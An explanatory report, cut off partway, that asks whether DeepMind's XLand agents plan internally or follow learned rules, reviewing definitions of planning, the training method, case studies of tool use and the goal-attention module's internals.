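# Do agents trained in XLand plan internally? Behaviour, mechanism and the missing evidence

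## What would it mean for a trained agent to plan inside its network?

XLand is a family of simulated three-dimensional worlds in which DeepMind trained two artificial agents, one in 2021 and another, the Adaptive Agent (AdA), in 2023. A program assembles each world from floors, ramps and coloured objects and pairs it with a goal, such as bringing a black cube near a purple one. This method, called procedural generation, gives researchers an almost endless supply of tasks, including tasks an agent did not train on.

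On unfamiliar tasks, both agents behave as if they are experimenting. They move objects around, and when one arrangement fails, they try another. AdA also improves over repeated attempts at the same task, although nothing in its network changes except the contents of its memory. The agents may be planning, meaning that their networks compute the likely results of different courses of action before they act. Or training may have given them many good rules for situations they do not recognise. Telling these explanations apart requires some background and a fairly strict definition of planning.

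Both agents were trained with reinforcement learning. At each step the agent, here a neural network, receives an observation and produces an action. The environment changes in response, and a number called the reward measures how good the new situation is. A training algorithm then adjusts the network's weights (the stored numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs) to make actions that led to more reward more likely. The result is the agent's *policy*, which assigns a probability to each possible action, given what the agent has observed so far.

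Most such networks also compute a *value estimate*, a prediction of the reward still to come:

$$V = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$ is a discount, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) sets the reward in XLand at 1 whenever the agent's goal holds and at 0 otherwise. Without the discount, value in XLand is therefore the expected number of steps on which the agent's goal holds.

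An XLand agent sees its world in the first person, and a wall may hide an object it needs. Its observations therefore show only part of the situation, which is called partial observability. A policy that reacted only to the current image would do badly, so the network needs a memory. In a recurrent network, the memory is a set of numbers that carries over from one step to the next and changes with each new observation. AdA instead uses a Transformer, a type of network that can use a stored sequence of past steps. In both cases, the memory keeps changing as the agent acts, even though the weights are fixed after training.

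The designers choose the reward, the layout of the network and the training algorithm, but they do not write the procedure that the trained network runs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of research on the internal workings of networks, makes the general point that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. The common label "model-free" therefore means only that the designers gave the agent no explicit model of its environment, which would be a component built to predict the results of actions. Training may or may not have produced something that makes such predictions.

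### Two machines in a maze

Suppose a maze has one junction. The left passage reaches the exit in four steps and the right passage in seven. Two steps into the left passage is a door that can't be seen from the junction and is shut one day in four. A walker who finds it shut must go back two steps and take the right passage, for a total of eleven steps.

The map machine stores a map of the maze and the probability that the door is open. At the junction, it calculates the expected length of both routes. Going left takes four steps if the door is open, which has a probability of three in four, and eleven if it is shut, for an average of 5.75. Going right always takes seven, so the machine turns left. If it finds the door shut, it marks this on its map, recalculates and turns back.

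The other machine, the table machine, follows a few entries: at the junction, go left; at a shut door, go back; at the junction with a shut door in memory, go right. It has no map and doesn't compare routes. A training procedure produced the entries over thousands of practice runs by keeping whatever shortened the walk.

The two machines make the same moves every day, whether the door is open or shut. If someone returns them to the junction after they have found the door shut that day, with their memories intact, both go straight to the right. An onlooker could say of either machine that it tested the door, learned from the result and did better the second time. That is a fair description of how both machines move, but only the map machine works that way internally.

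Anyone who can open the machines can still find the difference. If they change the length of the left passage on the map machine's map from four steps to ten, without changing the maze itself, the machine will turn right, because it now calculates 10.25 for the left route and seven for the right. The table machine has no stored passage length to change. One could also try to tell the machines apart from outside, by moving the exit and giving both its new position. The map machine would recalculate, and the table machine would walk to the old spot unless its training had included moved exits and its table had grown to cover them.

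The table machine works by a *learned rule*, which maps what the agent has observed to an action without comparing possible futures when the agent acts. The XLand papers call this a "heuristic". Such a rule can be sophisticated. It can depend on memory, the goal and long stretches of past experience, and a network with hundreds of millions of weights can hold rules that nobody could write down.

A variant of the table machine comes closer to planning. Instead of an instruction to go left, it stores two averages from its practice runs, 5.75 for the left passage and 7 for the right, and picks the passage with the smaller number. These numbers are in effect value estimates, and they do concern the future. But at the junction the machine looks up a summary of earlier walks without laying out any route. Trained agents often contain value estimates, so it is worth settling in advance whether looking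 them up counts as planning.

### Three conditions

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, offer a definition that does settle it. They needed one that could apply to an agent without any handwritten planning machinery, because they were studying such an agent, a player of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban (their experiments led them to conclude that it does plan). By a plan they mean a sequence of potential future actions. An agent plans, on their account, if it meets three conditions:

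- it forms plans;
- it evaluates them by predicting their consequences;
- the plans influence what it does.

The variant with two stored averages fails the first condition because it forms no sequence of actions. An agent that followed a complete memorised route without predicting where it would lead would fail the second. A network that computes a good route in its layers but doesn't use it to choose its moves would fail the third.

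Each condition calls for its own kind of evidence. For the first, Bush and colleagues look inside the network for information about the agent's future actions or their effects. The second requires signs that the agent avoids or improves bad plans. The third requires researchers to show that altering the plan inside the network changes the agent's behaviour to match.

This is decision-time planning, which takes place while the agent is choosing what to do. Older definitions in reinforcement learning required the agent to consult an explicit model of its environment, and the best-known planning programs meet that requirement. DeepMind's programmers gave AlphaZero the rules of its games and a search procedure. Its successor, MuZero, learns its own model but still applies a handwritten procedure to it, Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a branching set of possible continuations and selects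 the action with the best predicted long-run result. We can establish that MuZero plans without examining its weights, because the search is written into its program.

Bush and colleagues drop the requirement for an explicit model and ask only that the agent predict consequences in some way. They point out that little else changes. Classical artificial intelligence treats planning as searching for a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to a goal, and neuroscientists describe it as choosing actions by how desirable their outcomes are. Both descriptions fit the three conditions.

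Only the looser definition is useful for the XLand agents, because neither XLand paper describes a handwritten search that runs while the agent acts. If these agents plan, training must have built the procedure into the weights. But the word "somehow" in the definition leaves open how much prediction counts as evaluation. A network that drops a route blocked by a wall may have predicted where the route leads and found that it fails, or it may have applied a rule about routes and walls. This makes the second condition the hardest of the three to establish, and in practice much depends on how convincing the signs of revision are.

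The definition also covers more than one procedure. An agent might form a single plan, find a fault in it and repair it. Or it might generate several possible futures and choose among them, as the map machine does with its two routes. This report calls the second procedure *internal search* when it happens inside a network. Internal search is a stronger claim than repairing a single plan, and it is what people usually mean when they ask whether an agent "thinks ahead".

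### What planning is easily confused with

Using a model during training is easily confused with planning at the moment of action. Suppose the map machine spends the night trying out routes on its map and writes the best move for each situation into a table. If it uses only the table the next day, it planned overnight but does not plan at the junction. *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Alver and Precup, 2022) treats decision-time planning and background planning as competing uses of a learned model. In decision-time planning, the agent uses the model to help select its current action. In background planning, as *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, the agent uses the model to improve itself while it is not interacting with the real environment.

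An agent's performance is a poor guide to whether it uses decision-time or background planning. Alver and Precup found that decision-time planning did worse than background planning when they compared classical versions of the two. They also found that in modern versions it could do as well or better, both when the agent learns its model as it goes and when it must transfer what it has learned to a changed task.

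*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), in which DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team presented AdA, accurately describes the agent's training method as model-based reinforcement learning. The learning algorithm, Muesli, trains a component that predicts rewards, values and action probabilities up to four steps ahead, and uses some of these predictions to calculate the targets towards which it adjusts the network. "Model-based" therefore describes how AdA learned, and does not establish whether AdA consults the model, or forms and evaluates plans, when it acts.

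People also confuse planning with having a *world model*, which is information inside an agent that predicts how the environment will respond to actions. An engineer could bolt a correct map onto the table machine without connecting the map to the wheels. Anyone who inspected the machine would find an accurate model of the maze, but every move would still come from the table. An agent can also have a good model and use it badly. *General agents contain world models* (2025) links an agent's competence to the existence of a recoverable world model, but allows for agents that learn a world model and fall far short of the paper's standard of competence because they make planning errors.

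Something similar happens in language models. *Represented but Not Used* (2026), a study of agents built on such models, cites recent findings that information researchers can very easily read from inside a network need not be what mainly drives its output. If an XLand agent contained a map of its surroundings, it would have one thing planning requires, but the first and third conditions would remain open.

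A table machine can also learn behaviour that is rewarded only much later. If the maze has a key at the entrance and a locked gate twenty steps further on, a table machine trained in such mazes will pick up the key, because runs that began with the key ended better and training strengthened that move. It prepares for the gate without representing a future in which the gate is locked and the key is missing. Reinforcement learning routinely produces this sort of foresight, since the quantity it maximises includes rewards far in the future.

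*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) reports that model-free agents with recurrent memory developed "planning-like behavior" without an explicit world model. The agents were trained in ForageWorld, a simulated environment where food sources run out, predators roam and the agent sees only part of its surroundings. Planning under the three conditions doesn't require an explicit model, so these agents might plan. Their behaviour alone doesn't show that they do, because a well-trained rule would also produce organised behaviour over long stretches of time.

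### The question about the XLand agents

In the 2021 paper, Stooke and colleagues are sometimes cautious about mechanism. Their summary lists trial-and-error experimentation, simple tool use and switching between the options within a goal as "emergent heuristic behaviours". They suggest that experimentation could be a general fallback when the agent cannot solve a task outright. Elsewhere they write that the agent evaluates its options on the fly and changes its mind, which is closer to a description of the map machine. The AdA paper goes further and credits its agent with "hypothesis-driven exploration". But behaviour that looks hypothesis-driven could arise in two ways. An agent might represent a possible hidden rule of its world, predict what would happen if the rule were true, and act to find out. Or it might have learned to try combinations of objects it has not yet tried, much as the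 table machine walks up to the door.

Whether the agents in the two papers plan or follow learned rules affects how we should expect them to behave on untested tasks. An agent that plans with an accurate model can work out a response to a situation unlike any in its training. A learned rule carries over only as far as the new situation resembles the training situations in the features the rule responds to. XLand's training tasks are so varied that a rule may carry over very far, which makes it hard to tell whether these agents plan. One of the two agents might plan and the other not, and a single network might plan a short route around an obstacle but follow a rule about which object to pick up first.

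## What is XLand, and how was the 2021 agent trained in it?

An XLand task combines a world, a game and one or two co-players who share the world with the agent. The world is the starting layout: floors at different heights, the ramps between them, the movable objects and the players' positions. Objects come in three colours (black, purple and yellow) and four shapes (cube, sphere, pyramid and slab). They roll, fall and collide under simulated physics. Players can pick objects up, and each player has one of two gadgets. The freezing gadget fixes an object in place for five seconds, and the tagging gadget removes an object or a player for three seconds before returning it to its starting point.

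Stooke and colleagues estimate that a 9-by-9 grid of tiles allows more than $10^{16}$ layouts. The program that builds the worlds connects their floors with ramps and makes sure that no training world contains a pit the agent can't get out of. The controls and physics stay the same from task to task. The 2021 version has no rules for turning objects into other objects. DeepMind added these "production rules" in XLand 2.0, which it built for AdA.

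### Goals and rewards

The game gives each player a goal that only that player can see. Goals are written in a small formal language whose basic statements, called predicates, are true or false at any moment. Predicates are built from four relations: *near* (within a metre), *on* (touching a floor of a given colour), *see* and *hold*. Applying these relations to the objects, players and floors gives 212 predicates.

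Predicates joined by "and" form an option, and options joined by "or" form a goal. Stooke and colleagues give an example with two options:

$$
\begin{aligned}
g = {} & [\text{hold}(\text{me, purple sphere}) \wedge \text{near}(\text{me, yellow sphere})] \\
& \vee [\text{near}(\text{me, yellow sphere}) \wedge \text{see}(\text{me, opponent}) \\
& \quad\; \wedge \neg\,\text{hold}(\text{opponent, yellow sphere})]
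\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\wedge$ means "and", $\vee$ means "or" and $\neg$ means "not". The player can hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. Or it can stand near the yellow sphere with an opponent in view who isn't holding that sphere. If $\phi_{ij}(s)$ is 1 when predicate $j$ of option $i$ is true in state $s$, and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$r_g(s) = \max_i \min_j \phi_{ij}(s)$$

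The minimum is 1 only if every predicate in an option is true, and the maximum is 1 if at least one option is complete. Suppose the agent is standing by the yellow sphere, holding the purple one, with no opponent in sight. The first option is complete, so the agent earns 1 on every step while this lasts. If it drops the purple sphere, neither option is complete and the reward falls to 0. An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes at normal speed, so no agent can score more than 900.

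The same language can also describe competitive games such as hide and seek, where one player's goal is to see the opponent and the other's is not to be seen. A goal can have up to three options of three predicates each, which allows more than $10^{18}$ possible goals.

### What the agent receives

At each step the agent receives a 96-by-72-pixel colour image from its own viewpoint. It also receives its acceleration, its previous action, whether it is holding an object, and the distance to that object and the force with which it is held. DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), the announcement that accompanied the paper, describes the goal as text. But in the paper, the goal enters the network as a matrix that marks which predicates belong to which option and which are negated.

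The policy never receives the reward. The network also produces a value estimate for the learning algorithm, and this part does receive the reward from the previous step, but it has no part in choosing actions. So when the agent arranges some cubes correctly, it has to recognise success from what it sees. The designers trained this ability directly. Alongside reinforcement learning, the network learned to predict which of its goal's predicates were currently true, with the simulator supplying the correct answers.

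A recurrent memory collects the observations, and a goal-attention module relates that memory to the goal and its options. The agent outputs one of 2,100 combinations of moving, turning, grabbing and using the gadget.

### How the agent learned

The innermost part of training is a reinforcement learning algorithm called V-MPO, which makes an action more probable when its outcome is better than the value estimate. The algorithm has no component that predicts the next state of the world. The discount is 0.99 per step, so a reward 100 steps (about 13 seconds) away counts for roughly 37% of an immediate one. Training therefore favours actions that bring reward within seconds much more strongly than those that bring it a minute later.

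V-MPO can't learn from a task on which the agent never scores, and it learns little from one the agent has already mastered. A second process, dynamic task generation, therefore screens every proposed task. The agent plays it ten times, and so does a control policy that acts at random. The task enters training only if it passes three filters:

- The agent rarely achieves a high score, so the task isn't too easy.
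- The agent usually beats the random policy by some margin, so the task isn't too hard.
- The random policy scores poorly, so success depends on what the agent does.

Each filter has adjustable thresholds. One of Stooke and colleagues' example settings excludes a task if any of the ten attempts scores above 450. Another requires the agent to beat the random policy by more than two points in all ten. As the agent improves, old tasks drop out and harder ones qualify. From the third generation onwards, the accepted tasks had stronger opponents, more competition and fewer options per goal.

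The thresholds change through population-based training. Several agents train in parallel, each with its own thresholds, and from time to time the system compares them. If one agent is clearly better than another, the system replaces the weaker agent's weights, thresholds and current training tasks with those of the better agent, then randomly changes some of the settings.

A score of 300 may be excellent in one game and poor in another, so to compare agents, Stooke and colleagues divide each agent's score in a game by an estimate of the best score that a mixture of already trained agents can achieve in it. They rank these normalised scores from worst to best and read off percentiles. A 10th percentile of 80% means that the agent reaches at least 80% of the estimated best score in about nine games out of ten. An agent can replace another only if it does at least as well at the 10th, 20th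 and 50th percentiles, so very high scores in some games can't make up for failure in many others. The first two generations used a simpler standard, *participation*, the share of tasks in which the agent earns any reward.

Training ran through five generations. Each started with new networks, taught by the best agent of the previous generation. For its first four billion steps, a new agent learned both to earn reward and to match its teacher's action probabilities, which is called distillation. The teacher also joined the pool of co-players. The 2021 agent is the best agent of the fifth generation. According to DeepMind, each agent in that generation trained for 200 billion steps, more than 800 years of play at normal speed, on 3.4 million tasks. These tasks combined about 700,000 games with only 4,000 worlds, so the agent's goals varied far more than its terrain.

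### Self reward-play

The first two generations didn't train on the ordinary reward. They trained on the change in it from one step to the next:

$$r^{\text{srp}}_t = |r_t - r_{t-1}|$$

Stooke and colleagues call this self reward-play. Suppose the goal is to have the black cube near the purple cube. Under the ordinary reward, an agent that has brought them together earns 1 on every step they stay there, so it does best to leave them alone. Under self reward-play, it earns 1 when the cubes come together and nothing while they stay there. To earn more, it must keep pulling them apart and bringing them together again until the episode ends. The discount drops to 0 at each change, so the agent learns to make the next change as fast as it can, without regard to what comes after.

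The ordinary reward can discourage an agent from touching anything. Because the policy doesn't see the reward, an agent that moves an object risks ending a rewarding situation without knowing it. Self reward-play removes this risk, since making the goal true and making it false earn the same reward. It also provides tasks of suitable difficulty, because an agent that has just made a change can often undo it. But the agent doesn't learn to stay in a rewarding state, so the last three generations trained on the ordinary reward to learn this.

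### Results in 2021

The main test set contained 1,678 pairings of a world and a game, each played with seven different co-players. The team excluded these worlds and games from training, along with any game that matched a test game after a swap of colours. The test games use the same 212 predicates as the training games, so they are new mostly in how they combine those predicates.

| Measure on the test set | After generation 2 | Final agent |
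|---|---|---|
| Participation | 91% | 95% |
| 10th percentile of normalised score | 23% | 82% |
| Median normalised score | 79% | 112% |

The median can exceed 100% because the reference is other trained agents' play, which may be far from perfect. A chart in DeepMind's announcement shows participation at 94% and the median at 110%. Self reward-play had already produced an agent that scored at least once in nine out of ten tasks. Most of the later improvement was in how long the agent kept its goal satisfied.

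Stooke and colleagues traced the remaining failures to four kinds of game. One requires the agent to put an opponent on a particular floor, and another requires it to make a co-player hold an object. The other two are single tasks. In one, a rare physics bug places the necessary object out of reach, and in the other, the agent has to place a co-player on a floor through a combination of two predicates. They judge all of these impossible even for a human. The agent scores in every other test task, but this is a modest standard because one rewarded step out of 900 counts as participation.

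The team ran ablations, retraining the agent with parts of the method removed to find out which ones mattered. In the early phase, the full method reached 84% participation after 16 billion steps. Removing dynamic task generation, the zero discount and self reward-play one after another lowered this considerably, and with all three gone the agent learned nothing useful. In a setting like that of the third generation, the team measured the 10th percentile instead. Removing population-based training lowered it by about 20%, and also replacing the goal-attention module with a simpler design lowered it by about another 30%. Removing dynamic task generation alone lowered it by about 65%, the largest drop in this setting. Training in generations also helped, as the fifth generation did better than the fourth even when the fourth trained for just as long.

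The team also wrote 42 tasks by hand, many of them unlike anything the generator would normally produce. They trained the finished agent on a selection of these for another 100 million steps, which took about 30 minutes. If 900 is taken as the best possible score, the agent scored 39% before this fine-tuning and 77% after it. A new network given the same amount of training scored 9% and failed completely on most of the tasks. In one task, the agent must get a co-player to a particular floor by leading it there. The agent never scored on this task before fine-tuning but did so consistently afterwards.

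Thirty minutes of computing gives the agent about 111,000 episodes of experience, or five months of continuous play at normal speed. This experience changes the agent's weights, whereas AdA improves over repeated attempts without any change to its weights.

### How emergent is the experimentation?

The agent's experimentation was "emergent", to use the paper's word, in the sense that nobody programmed it and the agent had no human demonstrations to copy. The Alignment Newsletter, a weekly publication on AI alignment, covered the work in an issue titled *Building agents that know how to experiment*, which implies that the agents have a general skill. But several parts of the training rewarded trying things out, some quite directly.

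Self reward-play is the clearest case. For two generations it rewarded agents for changing whether their goal was true, which in many games means moving objects. During those generations, population-based training favoured the agents that got a reward in the most tasks, even if only briefly.

During distillation, a student copied its teacher only on steps that followed an unrewarded state. When the teacher's goal was already satisfied, the student was free to act differently. The third generation therefore learned from the second mainly how to act when the goal is not yet met, and the second had been trained to change things as quickly as possible.

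This training would strengthen a simple learned rule: while the goal looks unsatisfied, pick up an object it mentions and put it somewhere else. It could also strengthen planning, since an agent that worked out which move would satisfy the goal would earn its reward sooner. Three generations of ordinary reward may have refined or replaced whatever the early agents learned. We can't tell from the ablations how much of it survived, because they measured participation and normalised scores. Stooke and colleagues did not report whether agents trained without self reward-play still rearrange objects when they are stuck.

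## What did the 2021 agent do when it met an unfamiliar problem?

Stooke and colleagues described three episodes in detail to show how the 2021 agent copes with unfamiliar situations. In one, the agent switches between the options of its goal. This episode is interesting mostly for the values read from inside the network. In the other two, which are the paper's main examples of tool use and experimentation, the agent has to rearrange objects to solve a physical problem.

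### The pyramid without a ramp

The agent's goal is to be near a purple pyramid on a raised floor. Unlike the training worlds, this world has no ramp up to that floor. The agent has some movable objects and the freezing gadget.

The agent first moves around a red block, apparently looking for a way up. Then it starts throwing objects. Around five seconds into the episode, a slab it threw lands partly on the upper floor, and the agent freezes it there. A moment later the pyramid is in view, with the slab leading up to it like a ramp. The agent's value estimate rises quickly, and it climbs the slab and reaches the pyramid.

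Stooke and colleagues offer two explanations for the throwing. The agent may have been looking for a ramp hidden under the objects, or it may have learned to stir up its surroundings when it doesn't know what to do. The agent isn't trying to build a ramp in either explanation. Stooke and colleagues take the jump in value as a sign that the agent understands it has found a solution, but the jump came after the slab was already in place.

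A planner could predict that the flat slab would make a slope if it leaned on the ledge and that a sphere wouldn't, so we would expect it to go to the slab first and set it against the ledge. The agent instead threw various objects, and one landed well. A rule-follower would behave like this if it had learned to throw things when stuck, to freeze objects in certain positions and to walk up slopes towards its target. Training could have taught it all three rules. The agent had always reached raised floors by walking up ramps, and freezing an object is useful whenever it might roll away or a co-player might take it.

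The freezing is the hardest part to explain by a rule, because the agent used the gadget just when the slab was in a useful position. If it did so because it predicted the climb, it was planning, though only a few seconds ahead. But an agent that freezes objects all the time will sometimes freeze a useful one by chance, and Stooke and colleagues don't report how often it froze objects that were no use to it.

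DeepMind's announcement includes three clips in which the same agents use objects to reach the pyramid in different ways, so the agents can't have been replaying one memorised sequence of moves in all three. The variety otherwise does little to show whether they planned, because a planner would adapt its solution to wherever the objects lay, and an agent that throws things until something works would also end up with a different solution each time.

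### Three cubes in a row

The other episode takes place in a large open room where the agent can reach only three cubes. The black and yellow cubes must each be near the purple cube but not near each other. The solution is to put the cubes in a row with the purple one in the middle.

The logic is simple, as the three statements can be true or false in only eight combinations, one of which satisfies the goal. But far fewer than one in eight random arrangements of the cubes in the room would work, because the cubes would usually lie more than a metre apart. Stooke and colleagues therefore call the task a very hard exploration problem.

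The agent starts by bringing the cubes together. At about ten seconds, it looks at the result, in which the yellow and black cubes are too close together, and begins to move the cubes around. It repeats this for several dozen seconds. At about 50 seconds, it "stumbles upon" an arrangement that satisfies the goal, looks again, and leaves the cubes alone.

Bringing all three cubes together was a sensible start because it makes two of the three statements true. A planner that could predict the effect of its next move would then need only one more move, carrying the yellow cube to the far side of the purple one. Instead, the agent spent about 40 seconds rearranging the cubes. We would expect this from a simple rule that self reward-play could have strengthened: keep moving the objects in the goal until the goal looks satisfied.

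A clumsy planner might also take 40 seconds. It could know where the yellow cube belongs and still drop it in the wrong place, or misjudge a one-metre distance in a small, coarse image. The paper doesn't report whether the agent's attempts came steadily closer to a row or whether it avoided arrangements that had already failed, both of which would help to know. Stooke and colleagues lean towards a learned fallback when they discuss this episode, but their introduction describes experimentation as "directed exploration", which suggests that the agent chooses what to try for a reason.

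It is more impressive that the agent stopped, because it had no access to the reward and had to recognise a correct arrangement by sight. But the designers had trained the network to recognise when a goal currently holds, and doing so doesn't require predicting anything. Stooke and colleagues also note that the agent's value estimate was low even after it had stopped. An agent that had worked out the arrangement in advance should have expected reward once the cubes were in place, so the low estimate counts slightly against planning in this episode.

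### Better play between generations

Stooke and colleagues also compared the final agents of the fourth and fifth generations on hand-authored games. The fifth-generation agent was clearly better, but not all of its improvements suggest more foresight.

When the fourth-generation agent is the seeker in hide and seek, it looks for the other player and stands still after finding them. It doesn't anticipate that the player is about to move out of view. The fifth-generation agent follows the player closely and rarely loses sight of them, which works better and also reduces its need to predict where the player will go.

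In another game, the agent has to keep a sphere from rolling to the bottom of a slope without holding it. The older agent repeatedly lifts and drops the sphere, earning reward during each short fall. The newer agent throws the sphere up the slope and blocks its way down, often trapping it against a wall, so that the agent keeps earning reward without moving. Reinforcement learning would strongly favour a position that earns reward for the rest of the episode if the agent had come across something similar in training, so this behaviour may not show planning, although it looks much more like a plan than the older agent's does.

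The agent's behaviour in a game modelled on rock-paper-scissors is weak evidence in the other direction. The agent earns reward for holding any sphere that the opponent's sphere doesn't beat, and this opponent always wants the yellow one. The fifth-generation agent takes the yellow sphere from the opponent and keeps it while the opponent tries to get it back. It doesn't specifically seek the purple sphere, which beats yellow and which the opponent doesn't want. An agent that compared the two options would probably have found that the purple sphere was easier to get and keep.

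### Where the agent failed

In some tasks a chasm separates the agent from the object it needs. The agent has to build a way across, and it can't get out if it falls in. Stooke and colleagues report that their agents fall in, which suggests to them that the agents "assume that they cannot get trapped".

The assumption could take two forms. A planner might predict that it will drop into the chasm, find a ramp and come up on the other side. Every low place in its training worlds had a way out, so the prediction would be reasonable, but this chasm has none. The error would be in the agent's model of the world, not in its planning. An agent that doesn't plan might have learned to head for the object and never had a reason to treat a drop as dangerous. Both agents would walk over the edge, so we can't tell from the fall which kind this one is. The fall does show that whatever the agent learned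 about drops came from worlds without traps, and that it didn't work out the danger from the look of the chasm.

The agent also fails when it needs several ramps to climb several floors. We would expect this if it made the first ramp by luck. To illustrate with made-up numbers, if a thrown object landed where it formed a ramp in one episode out of ten, two independent lucky landings would occur in about one episode out of a hundred, and three in about one out of a thousand. An agent that built each ramp on purpose and succeeded nine times out of ten would build two ramps in about 81% of episodes.

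Building several ramps is also harder for a planner than this arithmetic suggests, because the planner has to bring objects up with it or find more on the next floor, and a frozen slab stays fixed for only five seconds. A planner that looked ahead only as far as the first ledge could get stuck there with nothing to build from. So the failure is stronger evidence against long plans than against short ones.

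In the third group of failed tasks, the agent must get another player to a certain place. In one of them the co-player follows the agent around, so the agent only has to walk to the target floor and wait. It never succeeds. Stooke and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of "theory-of-mind", an understanding of what the other player wants or will do. The agent can't see the co-player's goal, and they write that it would have to discover the goal by experimenting with the co-player's behaviour, "which our agent does not do".

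That is an important limit on the agent's experimentation. If the agent had a general method for forming guesses and testing them, we might expect it to use the method on players as well as cubes. A rule about picking up and moving objects wouldn't apply to players. But a planner could also fail here if its model of other players didn't include followers. The agent later succeeded at this task after 30 minutes of extra training, which fits both accounts because the training could have added a rule or corrected a model.

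### What the case studies leave out

Stooke and colleagues chose their three episodes because they show "interesting emergent behaviours", so we don't know how typical they are. The paper doesn't report a success rate for the pyramid or the cubes over repeated runs, or how many episodes the team watched before choosing these.

DeepMind said in its announcement that the behaviours "often appear to be accidental" but occur consistently. An agent could fit both descriptions without planning. If it throws objects until it can reach its goal, each useful landing is an accident, but it may still succeed in most episodes. As an example of the agent's progress, DeepMind also charted its scores on a task labelled "Tool use" at three points in training. But a score counts rewarded steps, so it combines how often the agent gets up to the pyramid with how soon it arrives and how long it stays.

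The appendix to the paper makes matters less clear. There Stooke and colleagues list all 42 hand-authored tasks and mark whether the agent ever reached a rewarding state in each. It failed in six:

- three tasks in which it has to lead or herd another player;
- one in which it can see a cube but can't go directly to it;
- "Tool Use Gap 2", the larger of two gaps in the floor;
- "Tool Use Climb 1", in which it must use objects to reach a higher floor where the target object is.

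The description of the climbing task fits the pyramid episode, where the agent succeeded. Perhaps "Tool Use Climb 1" is a harder version that needs more than one ramp, but then nothing else on the list looks like the pyramid task. The accounts of the gap tasks also conflict, because the main text describes them as failures while the appendix marks the smaller gap as one where the agent scored. Someone may have swapped two of the marks, which would explain both conflicts, or the pyramid success may have been too rare to show up in the evaluation. Published success rates would have settled this.

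The agent failed the task with the visible cube, which called for a detour away from the target, a natural use for planning. But it scored in a similar task where the target was a floor instead of a cube. With one result each way and no success rates for either task, we can't conclude much about detours.

The case studies also need a comparison with an agent that can pick up objects but throws them in random directions, walks up any slope it sees and stops when its goal looks satisfied. The random policy that the team used to filter training tasks isn't suitable, because it picks a new action at every step and would seldom carry a cube anywhere. If the comparison agent reached the pyramid as often as the 2021 agent, there would be no reason to think that the 2021 agent's throws were guided. If it did much worse, the throws probably were guided, though a learned rule about where to throw could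 guide them as well as a plan could.

Stooke and colleagues did measure how the agent handles another unfamiliar situation, a goal that changes partway through an episode, which never happened in training. They took 500 simple tasks from the test set, each with a one-predicate goal, and extended the episodes to one and a half times the usual length. After the first third, about a minute, they gave the agent a new goal. It then scored almost the same as an agent whose memory they had wiped when the goal changed.

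After the goal changed, the agent that kept its memory did about as well as one that started afresh. "Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents" takes this as evidence of robustness, and it is. But the agent that kept its memory had already spent a minute in the world. If it had built a map and used it to plan a route to the new target, we might expect it to do better than the other agent. The tasks may have been too easy for a map to matter, or the surprise of a new goal may have hurt the agent's performance about as much as the map helped.

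## What have researchers read from the inside of the 2021 agent?

Stooke and colleagues also looked inside the 2021 agent's network while it played. They had designed the network to estimate, at every step, how much reward each option of its goal would bring, so those estimates were easy to find. To find other information, they recorded the network's activity over thousands of episodes and searched for patterns that matched facts about the game.

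### How the agent compares its options

The option estimates come from the goal-attention module, or GOAT, which sits between the agent's memory and its choice of action. The memory is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a common type of recurrent network. It receives the images and other observations but not the goal. The goal enters only afterwards, in three steps that the module repeats every time the agent acts:

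1. For the whole goal, and again for each option by itself, the module picks out the relevant parts of the memory. It also uses the network's predictions of which predicates are currently true. This produces a list of numbers, or vector, for the whole goal and one for each option.
2. From each vector, the module estimates a value. For an option, this is the reward the agent could expect if it pursued only that option until the end of the episode.
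3. The module blends the vectors into one, giving more weight to those with higher values. The policy chooses an action on the basis of this blend.

If $\hat{h}^{[0]}$ and $\hat{v}^{[0]}$ are the vector and value for the whole goal, and higher indices stand for the options, the blend is

$$\hat{h} = \sum_i \alpha_i\, \hat{h}^{[i]}, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp(\hat{v}^{[i]}/0.1)}{\sum_j \exp(\hat{v}^{[j]}/0.1)}$$

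Dividing the values by 0.1 exaggerates the differences between them. Suppose the whole goal has a value of 2.0, the first option 2.3 and two other options 1.5 each. The first option's vector then gets about 95% of the weight. Stooke and colleagues describe the module as switching to an option when its value exceeds that of the whole goal, which is nearly accurate when one vector gets this much of the weight.

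The whole goal needs its own value because it can be worth more than any single option. An agent that earns reward for holding either of two spheres can go for the second if an opponent takes the first.

GOAT compares prospects, but only as the table machine did in the variant that picked the smaller of two stored averages. GOAT computes its numbers afresh at each step instead of looking them up, but nothing in its design lays out the actions that would satisfy an option. It uses the same weights for every option and for the whole goal, so what the network learns from single-option goals can also help when that option is one of three.

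Training produced the estimates, but the designers built in the step that compares them. A commenter on *How DeepMind's Generally Capable Agents Were Trained*, an explanation of the paper on the forum LessWrong, notes that the module has one copy per option, which builds in the meaning of "or". The commenter warns that people may overestimate the paper's achievement if they imagine an agent that receives its goals in language.

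Stooke and colleagues wanted the network to estimate "what would happen if the policy's goal was different". They could have run a separate copy of the agent for each option, each with its own memory, but placing GOAT after the memory lets all the options share a single memory.

This layout also limits where a plan could be. The LSTM doesn't receive the goal, and GOAT, which does, has no memory of its own. If GOAT worked out a route to an object, it would have to work it out again at the next step, in a single pass through a few layers. The LSTM could help by storing a map useful for any goal, and it might infer something about the current goal from the agent's own movements. So the agent could still plan, but a long search aimed at a particular goal would be hard to fit into this network.

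### The yellow sphere

In the option-switching case study, the agent's goal has three options, each with one predicate. One rewards the agent when the black pyramid is on the orange floor, and another when the pyramid is near a yellow sphere. At the start, the agent can see the pyramid and the floor, but the sphere is behind the agent.

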